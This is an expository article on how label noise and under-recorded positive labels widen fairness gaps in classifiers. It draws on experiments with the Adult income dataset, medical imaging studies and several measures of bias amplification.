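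The label's definition of income is also not quite clear. UCI's *Census-Income Database* (2000), which documents a larger sister dataset, says that dataset's label uses total personal income "rather than the 'adjusted gross income'" and may therefore behave differently from Adult's. Adjusted gross income is income after certain tax deductions, so if Adult's label uses it, someone who earned slightly more than 50,000 dollars could correctly be labelled "low". The same documentation warns that conclusions about the population require the survey's weights, because records represent different numbers of people. Adult has a weight column, but Ding and colleagues could not match it to any weight in the survey. Women make up only a third of the records, so unweighted results describe the dataset and not American workers in 1994.

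### The design

Chen and colleagues chose a target group, left its labels alone, and flipped everybody else's with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. They did this for three target groups: African Americans, women, and people whose native country is not the United States, whom they call immigrants. (Ding and colleagues found that people born in Russia or Guyana appear in Adult with an unknown native country, so the last group depends slightly on how one treats unknowns.)

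They used five-fold cross-validation, splitting the people into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and rotating until each part had been the test set. For each split and noise rate, they drew the random flips five times and averaged the results. Their plots show the median over the five splits, with error bars of one standard deviation.

The experiments compared four methods: three that produce a halfspace (logistic regression, gradient descent on the LeakyReLU loss, and Filtertron) and one that does not, a random forest with trees up to 20 levels deep. They measured each method's accuracy on the whole test set and among the target group's high earners. The second measure is the group's true positive rate if the original labels are right.

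Some of these rates are based on few people. Each test set contains only about 120 high-income African Americans, compared with about 350 high-income women and 195 high-income immigrants. If a classifier correctly identifies half of the 120, that rate has a standard deviation of almost 5 percentage points due to chance. A gap of a few points between two methods in one split would therefore be weak evidence that one method is better.

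### How the flips change recorded incomes

When African Americans are the target group, the data include about 44,150 other people, of whom about 11,090 have high incomes. At a noise rate of 0.4, about 4,440 of these high earners' labels flip to "low", and about 13,230 low earners' labels flip to "high". The flip rate is the same in both directions, but there are about three times as many low earners, so the share of non-African Americans labeled "high" rises from 25% to 45%.

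| Target group | High earners in the group | High earners among everyone else | Everyone else's recorded rate at 0.4 noise | False share of everyone else's "high" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 12.5% | 25% | 45% | 67% |
| Women | 11% | 30% | 46% | 60% |
| Immigrants | 19% | 24% | 45% | 67% |

Immigrants start out closest to everyone else, and the label flips change their relative position most. Their true rate of high income is about 5 percentage points lower than everyone else's, but their recorded rate is about 25 points lower. Everyone else is 1.3 times as likely as immigrants to have a high income, but 3.4 times as likely to have a "high" label.

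The loan example had nearly the same proportions as the experiment on African Americans. Repeating its calculation with the Adult shares at a noise rate of 0.4 gives a high earner in the target group a score of 0.25 for African Americans, 0.31 for women and 0.36 for immigrants. The score drops below one half at noise rates of about 0.24, 0.27 and 0.30 respectively. The calculation assumes a feature that reveals income perfectly, and Adult has no such feature. On the real data we should expect the classifier to miss many high earners even without added noise, and to miss gradually more as the noise rate rises.

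Even without added label noise, the boosted decision trees that Ding and colleagues trained on their rebuilt version of Adult correctly identified only 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black high earners. Flipping other people's labels widens that gap.

### What the researchers found

The four methods had very similar overall accuracy in all three experiments, but Filtertron found a noticeably larger share of the target group's high earners than logistic regression or LeakyReLU did. The random forest was about level with Filtertron on this measure. Chen and colleagues present these results in plots and prose. The exact values are in the stored output included in *Code for "Classification Under Misspecification"*, which they published on GitHub.

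LeakyReLU also had the highest false negative rate outside the target group. Chen and colleagues call this particularly problematic for equality of opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates. If anything, though, a high false negative rate in both groups narrows the gap between them. Taken at face value, the result suggests that LeakyReLU performed badly for everyone, which is a different problem from unequal opportunity.

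Moitra, one of the researchers, attributes the results in the slides *Learning with Massart Noise, and Connections to Fairness* to methods such as logistic regression compromising accuracy on demographic groups to achieve good overall accuracy. This can't fully explain the results, because high-income African Americans are 1.2% of the people in Adult, so sacrificing their accuracy gains little overall, and two of the four methods reached similar overall accuracy without doing so. The loan example suggests a better explanation, which is that logistic regression minimises a loss other than the number of mistakes, so it can classify a group poorly without gaining any overall accuracy.

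### Similar accuracy on noisy test labels

Chen and colleagues flipped the test labels as well as the training labels because their theorem concerns error on noisy data. They left the target group's labels unchanged, so its true positive rates are unaffected, but the overall accuracy figures become almost uninformative.

When 40% of the labels outside the target group are flipped, a classifier that is right about a share A of the people there agrees with a share 0.4 + 0.2A of their noisy labels. Measured against those labels, any difference in accuracy between two classifiers therefore shrinks to a fifth. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reports an accuracy of 85.4% for logistic regression and 86.5% for a random forest on Adult without added noise. Outside the target group, a gap of that size would shrink to about 0.2 percentage points.

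The next table shows the results of this formula for several rules, with African Americans as the target group. The logistic regression figures use the accuracies that Ding and colleagues report for a model trained on the original labels (85% overall and 91.4% for Black people).

| Rule | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on test labels with 0.4 noise |
|---|---|---|
| Predict "low" for everybody | 76.1% | 58.1% |
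| Logistic regression, but "low" for all African Americans | 84.6% | 59.8% |
| Logistic regression | 85.0% | 60.2% |
| Perfect prediction | 100% | 63.8% |

The overall accuracy of logistic regression differs by only about two points from that of a rule that ignores the features. Misclassifying every high-income African American lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points. The four methods would probably have had similar overall accuracy however they treated the target group, so the similarity is weak evidence that Filtertron improves results for the group without reducing overall accuracy.

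The original labels were available, and scoring the classifiers on them as well would have solved the problem. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) tests on clean data in a different experiment on Adult, after switching the recorded sex of 20% of the people in the training data.

The two measurements also don't show how many low earners in the target group a classifier wrongly labels "high". A method that predicts high incomes more often will find more of the high earners, even if it is no better at telling them from low earners. If Filtertron misclassified an extra 5% of low-income African Americans, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. The published version of Chen and colleagues' paper adds a plot for high earners outside the target group, which helps a little. But if that plot uses the flipped labels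 to identify high earners, then at a noise rate of 0.4 two thirds of the people it includes actually have low incomes, and a perfect classifier would score only about 33%.

### Without the demographic fields

Lenders and employers are often not allowed to use race or sex, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments without the relevant field. They flipped the labels as before, then removed race in the experiment on African Americans, sex in the one on women, and native country in the one on immigrants.

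Logistic regression's false negative rate among African Americans still rose dramatically as the noise in other people's labels increased. Unlike the simplest version of the loan example, Adult has many proxy features. The clearest proxy for sex is the "relationship" column, which contains the values "husband" and "wife". No column indicates race as directly, but occupation, education and marital status together may have partly served as a proxy for it. The experiment doesn't identify which features were responsible.

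LeakyReLU, by contrast, was among the worst methods for the target group with the demographic fields, but without them it had the lowest false negative rate of all four at high noise. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than the others', as one would expect if it simply predicted "high" more often, though the reported measurements can't confirm this. A ranking that reverses when one column is removed is a poor basis for choosing a method. The result for logistic regression is more useful because it held in both versions.

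### Two other possible causes

In their simulation with artificial data, Chen and colleagues compared restricted noise with uniform noise at the same rate. They describe no such comparison for Adult, and their code has separate settings for the two kinds of noise only for the artificial data. It is therefore unclear how much of the harm on Adult comes from the noise being unequal and how much from the large amount of noise.

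The amount of noise, rather than the difference between groups, may be the cause. At a two-way noise rate of 0.4, everyone outside the target group has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of being recorded as a high earner. The logistic curve is almost straight in that range, so the model has to fit people's true chances of a high income with a nearly straight line. When only a quarter of people have high incomes, such a line may put too few people above one half in every group. Flipping the target group's labels at the same rate would test this. If its high earners then did better, as qualified minority borrowers did in the loan example, unequal noise would be the cause.

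A smaller question is how much regularisation the logistic regression used. Regularisation penalises large weights, which shrinks coefficients much as noise does. Chen and colleagues write that they used very little, and give the strength as 1/C = N/50. In scikit-learn, the library they used, the default for 1/C is 1. If N is the number of training records, about 39,000, the printed formula makes the penalty about 780 times the default. The formula may be inverted. If it is correct, the penalty shrank the weights on race, education and hours, which could have made the harm either larger or smaller.

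### How realistic is the noise?

The researchers flipped the labels artificially. For that reason, in *Author Response*, their reply to the paper's reviewers, they call the results striking "but still only a proof-of-concept". They write that a compelling demonstration would use real data on which their method was demonstrably fairer. In the published paper, they likewise describe the method's benefits for the target groups as purely empirical observations.

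One reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper doubted that misreporting caused by low trust is the kind of noise the theory covers, and asked for tests on data where such effects occur. The objection is good, and the design of the experiments strengthens it. Members of a distrustful minority give false answers in the microcredit story, but in the Adult experiments the minority's labels are left intact and everyone else's are wrong. The experiments therefore don't show what happens to a group whose own labels are unreliable.

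The errors also follow a different pattern from most that researchers have measured. Self-reports of loans and drug use were wrong mostly in one direction, whereas the flips in Adult go both ways at the same rate. Even at a flip rate of 0.1, a quarter of the "high" labels outside the African American target group are false, and at 0.4 two thirds are. Income surveys are unlikely to be this inaccurate.

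A milder version could still arise if an audit finds that an agency's records about a minority are unreliable and the agency corrects only those records. The minority would then have the cleanest labels in the data, as in the experiment, and a logistic regression trained on that data could miss more qualified minority members than one would expect from such good records. Whether the effect is noticeable at realistic noise rates depends on the data, and the lowest nonzero rate Chen and colleagues tested was 0.1.

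### The 50,000-dollar threshold

Ding and colleagues criticize Adult mainly for its income threshold of 50,000 dollars. In 1994, the median income in the United States was 26,000 dollars, and the threshold was at the 76th percentile. It was at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women, so few members of these groups have a positive label.

Accuracy within the groups is misleading because so few of their members have incomes above the threshold. Predicting "low" for everyone would be right for 87.5% of the Black people in Adult and 89% of the women. Logistic regression is right for 91.4% and 92.7%, which is only about four points better, although both figures exceed its 85% accuracy on the whole dataset. The threshold may also help explain why Chen, Johansson and Sontag estimated that men's incomes in Adult are harder to predict than women's even without added noise.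 Flipping the men's labels therefore widens a difference that the dataset already has.

Using their rebuilt data, which include exact incomes, Ding and colleagues moved the threshold from 6,000 dollars up to about 70,000. Both the accuracy of the classifier and the gaps between groups varied substantially. They did not add label noise, but the loan example suggests how its effect would depend on the threshold. With a threshold near the median, about half the people outside the target group would count as high earners, so the flips would roughly cancel out. The target group's base rate would also be closer to one half, and fewer of its high earners should fall below the cut-off. With a very low threshold, most people in every group would count as high earners, and the error could reverse, with the model wrongly predicting "high" for members of the target group. The size of the harm in Chen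 and colleagues' experiments, and perhaps its direction, therefore depends on the income threshold that the creators of Adult chose in the 1990s.

The gap that exists before any flips also appears in newer data. Ding and colleagues built a replacement called ACSIncome from the American Community Survey, a much larger survey that people must answer by law. In the 2018 data, with about 1.6 million records and the same 50,000-dollar threshold, boosted trees found 66.5% of White high earners and 51.7% of Black ones. Both rates are higher than on the 1994 data, but the gap grew from 11.5 to 14.8 percentage points. ACSIncome would still be a better dataset for repeating the experiment. About 37% of its people are above the threshold, and the small groups contain far more high earners, so the results would vary less by chance.

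### Related experiments since 2020

Several later papers add label errors to Adult in other ways. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) has the closest design. It trains logistic regression after changing labels in one sex only. One version labels some low-earning men as "high", so the errors are all outside the disadvantaged group, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment on women. But these errors go in only one direction. At a rate of 0.4, they would raise men's recorded rate of high incomes from 30% to 58%, whereas two-way flips raise it to 46%. The other version relabels high-earning women, so it under-records their high incomes.

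*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (2021) uses less noise, flipping 10% of the training labels. In one version, the flips target particular groups. The paper tests a method that chooses which records to train on. On Adult, this method ranked first or second for accuracy and for fairness among methods meant to be both fair and robust.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) searches for the data errors that cause the most harm and reports that, at rates of up to 10%, they significantly reduce both accuracy and fairness for every model tested. Under these errors, logistic regression on Adult had a gap of 0.49 between groups on the paper's fairness measure, despite a standard fairness correction that reweights the training records. These are worst cases, so random flips at the same rate should do less harm.

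In the same stress tests, random forests were more robust than single decision trees or neural networks, which agrees with the forest's good results in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Other flexible models may not do as well. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) compared models under label noise that affects groups unequally. Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, appeared to perform better than boosted trees, but their advantage depended on tuning and their results varied more from run to run.

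## When the minority's own positive labels are under-recorded

In the loan example and in Chen and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the minority's labels were correct and other people's were noisy. The more familiar problem is that positive cases in the disadvantaged group go unrecorded, as when doctors overlook heart disease in women. This harms the group whose labels are wrong, and a few hundred wrong labels among tens of thousands can be enough to do so.

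### How missed positives raise the cut-off

Let f be the share of the group's true positives that the records miss. With no false positives, the earlier formula for the chance q of a positive record, given a true chance p, reduces to

q = (1 − f)p.

Suppose a classifier perfectly estimates q, the probability that a person has a positive record, and accepts everyone with q > 0.5. Because q = (1 − f)p, it accepts only people whose true probability p is above 0.5/(1 − f). If 20% of true positives are recorded as negative (f = 0.2), the cut-off for p is 0.625. A borrower with a 60% chance of repaying then has only a 48% chance of a positive record, so the lender refuses the loan.

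| Share of true positives missed | True chance needed for acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | Nobody qualifies |

For a general cut-off t, a member of the group needs a true probability of at least t/(1 − f), where f is the share of the group's positives that the records miss. If a lender requires an 80% predicted chance of repayment and its records miss 20% of one group's repayments, it in effect approves only applicants from that group who are certain to repay.

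Under-recording harms people whose true chance p of a positive label lies between one half and the raised cut-off. If the features fully determined the true label, p would always be 0 or 1, so nobody would be in that range and no decision would change until f reached one half. The harm is therefore greatest where outcomes are hard to predict.

If a group's positive and negative labels are flipped at equal rates, a cut-off of one half does not move, provided the model can fit each group's probabilities. When the minority's positives are under-recorded, even a model that fits well makes wrong decisions, because the recorded probabilities are too low. A cut-off of one half on the recorded probabilities is then equivalent to a higher cut-off on the true ones, and more data or a more flexible model only reproduces that higher cut-off more exactly.

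Since q is p multiplied by a constant, the order of people within the group stays the same. A test of how well the classifier ranks them would therefore not reveal any error.

### Groups the model can and cannot recognise

The raised cut-off applies to the group alone only if the model can tell who belongs to it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the recorded chance for given features as an average of the groups' separate chances, weighted by how likely somebody with those features is to belong to each group. Suppose that people with the same features have the same true chance p in both groups, and that a share s of them belong to the under-recorded group. The recorded chance is then

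(1 − s)p + s(1 − f)p = (1 − sf)p,

and the cut-off on the true scale becomes 0.5/(1 − sf).

If proxy features identify the group perfectly, s is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. At f = 0.2, members then need a true chance of 0.625 to be classified as positive, while others still need 0.5. If the features carry no information about group membership, s is the group's share of the population, and everyone faces the same cut-off. At the same f, it is 0.51 if the group makes up a tenth of the population and 0.56 if it makes up half. So when the features don't identify the group, under-recording does little harm if the group is small but harms everyone if it is large.

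### Eight experiments with clean test labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this kind of error on eight combinations of dataset and group attribute. They relabelled a share f of the disadvantaged group's positives as negatives in the training and validation data, but left the test labels unchanged. The models did not receive the group attribute itself. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times and measured the gap in true positive rates (the advantaged group's rate minus the disadvantaged group's).

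They also trained a second classifier to predict the group from the other features and measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The results in the table come from deep networks for the two image datasets and logistic regression for the rest.

| Data and under-recorded group | AUC for guessing the group | Gap at f = 0 | Gap at f = 0.2 | Gap at f = 0.8 |
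|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Crime, communities that are not white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Adult, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin photographs, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| German credit, people aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
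| Folktables employment, people who are not white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On Adult, the share of high-earning women that logistic regression correctly identified fell from 53% to 40% at f = 0.2 and to 7% at f = 0.8, while the share for men stayed at 60% or 61%. Only 11% of the women in Adult have high incomes, so f = 0.2 changes about 285 labels in a training set of 39,000. Chen and colleagues' lowest noise rate changed thousands.

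Flexible models did not help. At f = 0.2, the gap between men and women was 0.20 for random forests and 0.18 for support vector classifiers, close to logistic regression's 0.21. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, random forests had handled noise in other people's labels well. This difference is expected from the cut-off formula, because a forest that accurately learns women's recorded probabilities also learns the raised cut-off.

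Of the eight combinations, the four in which the group was easiest to guess had the largest gaps at f = 0.8. The combinations differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for the role of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also removed features from a single dataset, Adult, one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with sex. The gap grew more slowly with f as sex became harder to guess. This is better evidence, although removing a feature can also remove information about income.

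### Small gaps on COMPAS and Folktables

The small change in the COMPAS gap is misleading, because the true positive rate fell sharply in both groups. In this dataset of criminal defendants, a positive label means that the person did not reoffend. As f rose from 0 to 0.8, logistic regression's true positive rate fell from 0.68 to 0.11 for African Americans and from 0.85 to 0.33 for white defendants. When all the African American positives were relabelled, the support vector classifier predicted reoffending for every non-reoffender in both groups, so the gap was zero.

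The formula for groups that the model cannot recognise explains much of this. Ceccon and colleagues count African Americans as 40% of the COMPAS data. If the features revealed nothing about race, the cut-off at f = 0.8 would be 0.5/(1 − 0.32), or about 0.74, for everybody. In the Folktables data, used to predict whether somebody has a job, people who are not white make up 11%, and the same calculation gives 0.55. True positive rates there fell much less, from 0.83 to 0.77 for white people and from 0.79 to 0.69 for others. Weak proxies kept the gap small in both datasets, but the damage was small only on Folktables.

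Removing proxies can therefore narrow a gap by spreading the errors to other people. To tell whether the under-recorded group gains, one has to check its own true positive rate.

### Is it better to leave the group out?

Ceccon and colleagues also tested the effect of removing members of the disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping the labels correct. On Adult, removing 80% of the women raised the gap only from 0.08 to 0.09, while removing all of them raised it to 0.21. The researchers conclude that the literature overemphasises under-representation in training data, but they warn practitioners not to neglect inclusion as a result. Their result is convincing for groups with plenty of records. It provides little evidence about a group with only a few dozen members, because about 2,500 women remained in the training data even after the 80% cut.

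The researchers then compared removing the group with keeping it under-recorded at f = 0.2, and concluded that removing it may be preferable. The next table gives the gaps for both options, with standard deviations over the ten repetitions.

| Data and group | Kept, with 20% of positives missed | Omitted from training |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.21 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.07 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.43 ± 0.04 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
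| Crime, not white | 0.39 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.13 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, dark skin | 0.16 ± 0.06 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.10 ± 0.14 | 0.06 ± 0.07 |
| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |
| Folktables, not white | 0.05 ± 0.04 | 0.05 ± 0.04 |

(The paper's own list of differences disagrees with these gaps in places. For the chest X-rays it has a difference of 0.03 in favour of keeping women in, where the gaps imply 0.03 in favour of leaving them out.)

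Omission never gives a larger gap in this table, but the difference is clearly larger than the variation between repetitions only for unmarried people. An average over ten repetitions varies less than a single repetition, so some of the smaller differences may also be real. However, the repetitions all draw on the same datasets, so the standard deviations don't show how much the result would vary on new data.

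The result for unmarried people is also poor evidence about label errors, since omitting them from training narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.29 even when every label was correct. A likely reason is that 45% of the married people in Adult have high incomes, compared with only 7% of the unmarried. A model trained on married people alone predicts high incomes more often. With random forests, the difference between the groups' rates of "high" predictions shrank by 5 percentage points. If the rate for married people stayed about the same, the forest labelled about 50 more of every 1,000 unmarried people "high", and only about 11 of those 50 had high incomes. The harm was much smaller with logistic regression.

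For women, the result depends on the model. Logistic regression gives a tie, but random forests had a gap of 0.30 when women were omitted and 0.20 when they were included with under-recorded positive labels. For support vector classifiers, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.18. So omission can sometimes be the lesser harm, but preferring it would be a bad general rule. A developer could also try to correct the labels, an option the comparison leaves out.

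### Deep networks and medical images

A network can recognise a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, and sex can't be deleted from the image like a column from a spreadsheet. In Ceccon and colleagues' experiment on the NIH X-rays, the network's true positive rate for women fell from 0.44 to 0.18 at f = 0.8 and to 0.03 when all their positives were relabelled. The rate for men rose from 0.46 to 0.59 at f = 0.8. The network had enough capacity to learn separate rules for the two sexes, so the relabelling did not harm men as it had harmed white defendants on COMPAS.

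Jones and Glocker relabelled 25% of one group's positives as negative in eleven combinations of medical image dataset and attribute. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy for the under-recorded group fell more as the group became easier to recognise. But all six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and the five below are photographs of skin or the retina, so something else about X-rays could be responsible.

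Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoid this problem by using one dataset for both cases. They used 60% of about 192,000 mammograms to train a network to detect dense breast tissue. They defined groups either by the maker of the X-ray machine, which a network could identify perfectly, or at random, so that a network could not identify them at all. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories as not dense.

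They set the cut-off so that 10% of the negatives in a validation set would be classified as positive, and did this with both correct and faulty validation labels. All the rates below use correct test labels.

| Group with missed positives | Share of images | Its true positive rate with all labels correct | After relabelling, cut-off set on correct labels | After relabelling, cut-off set on faulty labels |
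|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GE | 8.3% | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Hologic | 89% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Random group | 33% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

When the network could recognise a small group, the harm stayed almost entirely within that group, and correct validation labels barely helped. The common cut-off depends mainly on the Hologic images, so it cannot adjust to the lower scores of a group that makes up 3% of the data. When the Hologic labels were faulty, correct validation labels repaired nearly all the damage, because most images needed a lower cut-off.

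The fall to 0.52 follows almost directly from how the researchers set the cut-off. At the full dataset's proportions, about 193 of every 1,000 images labelled "not dense" really show dense tissue. The rule allows only 100 positive results per 1,000 of these images, so the cut-off has to reject at least 93 of the 193, even if the network makes no other mistakes. A developer with a small budget for checking labels might therefore spend it on the validation set first, at least when the errors affect a large group. The study is limited in that it treats the original density labels as correct, tests a single error rate, and uses machine makers in place of demographic groups.

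### Errors in outlines

In image segmentation, a network outlines an object by classifying each pixel as inside or outside it. A training outline that is too tight labels positive pixels along the object's edge as negative. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) shrank the outlines of women's faces, but not men's, in a collection of 30,000 face images. They scored the network by the area its outline shared with the correct one, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. The network scored 5.5 points lower on women than on men when half of the women's outlines were too tight, 17.0 points lower when three quarters were, and 21.0 points lower when all were.

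The sharp rise after one half fits the cut-off formula. Most pixels at the edge of a face are easy to classify, so their true chance of being positive is close to 1, and the network should keep classifying them as positive until the records miss more than half. Under-recording of incomes or diagnoses does harm at much lower rates because incomes and diagnoses are harder to predict.

The same experiment also shows that a network can strengthen its own proxies for sex, whereas logistic regression can only put more weight on the proxies in its input. As the share of tight outlines rose from zero to 100%, the distance between the average man and the average woman in the network's internal features grew from 7.5 to 19.0. Recognising sex had become useful for predicting the faulty outlines.

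Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, studied label errors in breast scans that had not been added artificially. They used tumour outlines drawn by experts and by an automatic tool that was less accurate for younger women. They trained one network on each set, with equal numbers of patients from three age groups, and scored both against the experts' outlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on expert outlines scored 0.040 lower for patients aged 40 or under than for the oldest group, and the network trained on the tool's outlines scored 0.066 lower. The tool's labels explain only part of this gap, since younger women's tumours were harder to outline even with expert labels. When the tool's outlines replaced the experts' in one age group at a time, and only where the two matched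 well, the gap for younger patients did not clearly change.

Both studies needed correct outlines to measure the harm. In the face experiment, the real gap was 17.0 points, but scoring against the faulty outlines gave a gap of 10.0. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one set of spine outlines twice, once against expert labels and once against machine-made ones. Of 63 tests for differences between groups, none was statistically significant with the expert labels, while 11 were with the machine-made labels.

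### Shifted scores in hospital data

These experiments all introduce label errors or start from known ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) instead looked for group differences in 117 chest X-ray models trained on ordinary hospital data. No model ranked the images of one racial group significantly better than another's at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But at the shared cut-off, false positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 healthy images at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

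Under-recording would produce this pattern, because it lowers a group's scores without changing their order. It would reduce the group's false positives along with its true positives, and Lotfinia and colleagues found that the group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the lowest true positive rate. But a real difference in how common a disease is would shift the scores in the same way, and the study does not identify the cause. Its test labels can't distinguish the two explanations either, since they count any finding missing from the radiologist's report as absent.

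## What it means for a classifier to amplify a disparity

A classifier amplifies a disparity if it makes the disparity larger, but researchers disagree about which baseline to compare it with. The loan example shows how much the answer depends on the baseline. With 40% of the majority's labels wrong, logistic regression accepted the 2,250 qualified majority borrowers and nobody else. In the table, each gap is the majority's rate minus the minority's, in percentage points.

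| Rate | Baseline | Gap in the baseline | Gap with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | True labels | 12.5 | 25 |
| Acceptance | Recorded labels | 32.5 | 25 |
| Acceptance | A separate model for each group | 12.5 | 25 |
| Accuracy on true labels | A separate model for each group | 0 | 12.5 |
| True positive rate | A classifier without errors | 0 | 100 |

The gap in the classifier's predictions is twice the gap in the true labels but 7.5 points smaller than the gap in the recorded labels, so the classifier amplifies the disparity relative to the true labels and dampens it relative to the recorded ones.

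### Comparing predictions with labels

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) subtract each group's rate of positive labels from its rate of positive predictions. A change counts as amplification if it moves the group further in the direction it already differed, and the measure averages the changes over the groups. Measured against the true labels, the majority's rate does not change and the minority's falls by 12.5 points, so the average is 6.25. Measured against the recorded labels, the majority's rate falls by 20 points, which counts as dampening, and the average is −3.75. The minority's figure is 12.5 in both cases, which is a reason to report the groups separately.

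*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) uses this measure with the dataset's labels as the baseline, and notes that zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the labels. When the labels are noisy, a classifier can score zero and still fail completely for one group. If the majority's noise rate in the loan example is 25%, the recorded gap is 25 points, the same as the gap in acceptances, so the measure is zero even though the lender rejects all 125 qualified minority borrowers.

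An older measure, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses each group's share of the positive cases. The majority makes up 94.7% of the truly qualified borrowers, 97.0% of those recorded as qualified and 100% of those accepted, so by this measure there is amplification even relative to the recorded labels. Wang and Russakovsky object that the measure mixes two kinds of error when a model predicts the group as well as the label. In one collection of photographs, men made up 70% of the people shown with a keyboard according to the labels and 83% according to the model. The excess came from predicting "man" too often, even though the model predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. Adjusting the cut-off for "man" reduced the measured amplification across all objects from 0.040 to 0.001.

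Another baseline uses random errors. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) randomly changes true labels until their F1 score, a common measure of accuracy on positive cases, matches the model's. It then checks whether the model's predictions reveal people's gender better than the altered labels do. In the loan example, about 1.3% of the labels would have to change, and only about two of the 125 qualified minority borrowers would lose their positive label. This baseline shows how far the classifier's errors are from random errors. However, guessing the group is a poor test when one group is small. The best guess of a borrower's group from the lender's decision would always be "majority", which would be right 90% of the time with either set of labels.

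### When acceptance rates hide the errors

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English language learners, describes amplification in terms of classification errors. Within a group, the predicted share of positives minus the true share equals the false positives minus the false negatives, each as a share of the group. These errors can cancel out. Suppose a lender rejects 60 of the 125 qualified minority borrowers and accepts 60 of the 875 unqualified ones. The minority's acceptance rate still equals its qualified share, 12.5%, so there is no amplification relative to the true labels, but its true positive rate is only 52%.

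COMPAS scores, which estimate the risk of reoffending, show a similar pattern. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly every cut-off, but a large gap in false positive rates between two racial groups at every realistic one.

Acceptance rates can also diverge when a model uses its data as well as possible. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even an ideal classifier may almost always predict one label if the features barely separate the two labels. Suppose that everybody in group A has a 55% chance of repaying, everybody in group B has a 45% chance, and the features provide no further information. The most accurate rule accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, so it accepts all of A and rejects all of B. This cut-off turns a 10-point gap in repayment rates into a 100-point gap in acceptance rates, even though every label is correct.

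### Comparing with separately trained models

Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, train a separate model on each group and a joint model on all groups, with equal numbers from each. They divide the joint model's accuracy gap between groups by the gap between the separate models. The separate models show how hard each group is for that type of model, so a ratio above 1 suggests that joint training further disadvantaged the harder group.

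They tested this by combining an easy image task, such as telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a hard one, such as telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Across 30 such combinations, the ratio was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. The joint model also had more training data, but in the example they plotted, the separate models were more accurate on average, so the amount of data does not explain the wider gap. When ResNet-18 estimated people's ages from photographs, accuracy was lowest for those whom annotators had labelled as Black. All but one of the gaps between this group and the others were larger than predicted from separate training.

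In the loan example, the separate models make no errors, so computing the ratio would require dividing by zero. The difference, 12.5 points, is more useful. The measured disparity also depends on the test labels. Against the recorded labels, the separate models are right for about 60% of the majority and 100% of the minority, while the joint model is right for about 60% and 87.5%. The gap seems to shrink from 40 points to 27.5, even though the joint model only added errors.

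### Which comparison suits which question

Finding out whether a lender's decisions exaggerate real differences between groups requires comparing them with the true labels, which are hard to get. Even if the gap between groups is larger in the decisions than in the true labels, this does not prove a fault in the training, as the 55% and 45% groups show. Equal gaps don't prove fairness either, since Wang and Russakovsky warn that a model can avoid amplification and still perpetuate past injustice.

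An engineer choosing between two models trained on the same data can rely on the recorded labels, since both models are measured against the same baseline. But recorded labels are a poor basis for judging a single model when one group's labels are noisier, because label errors that widen the recorded gap between groups make the classifier look better.

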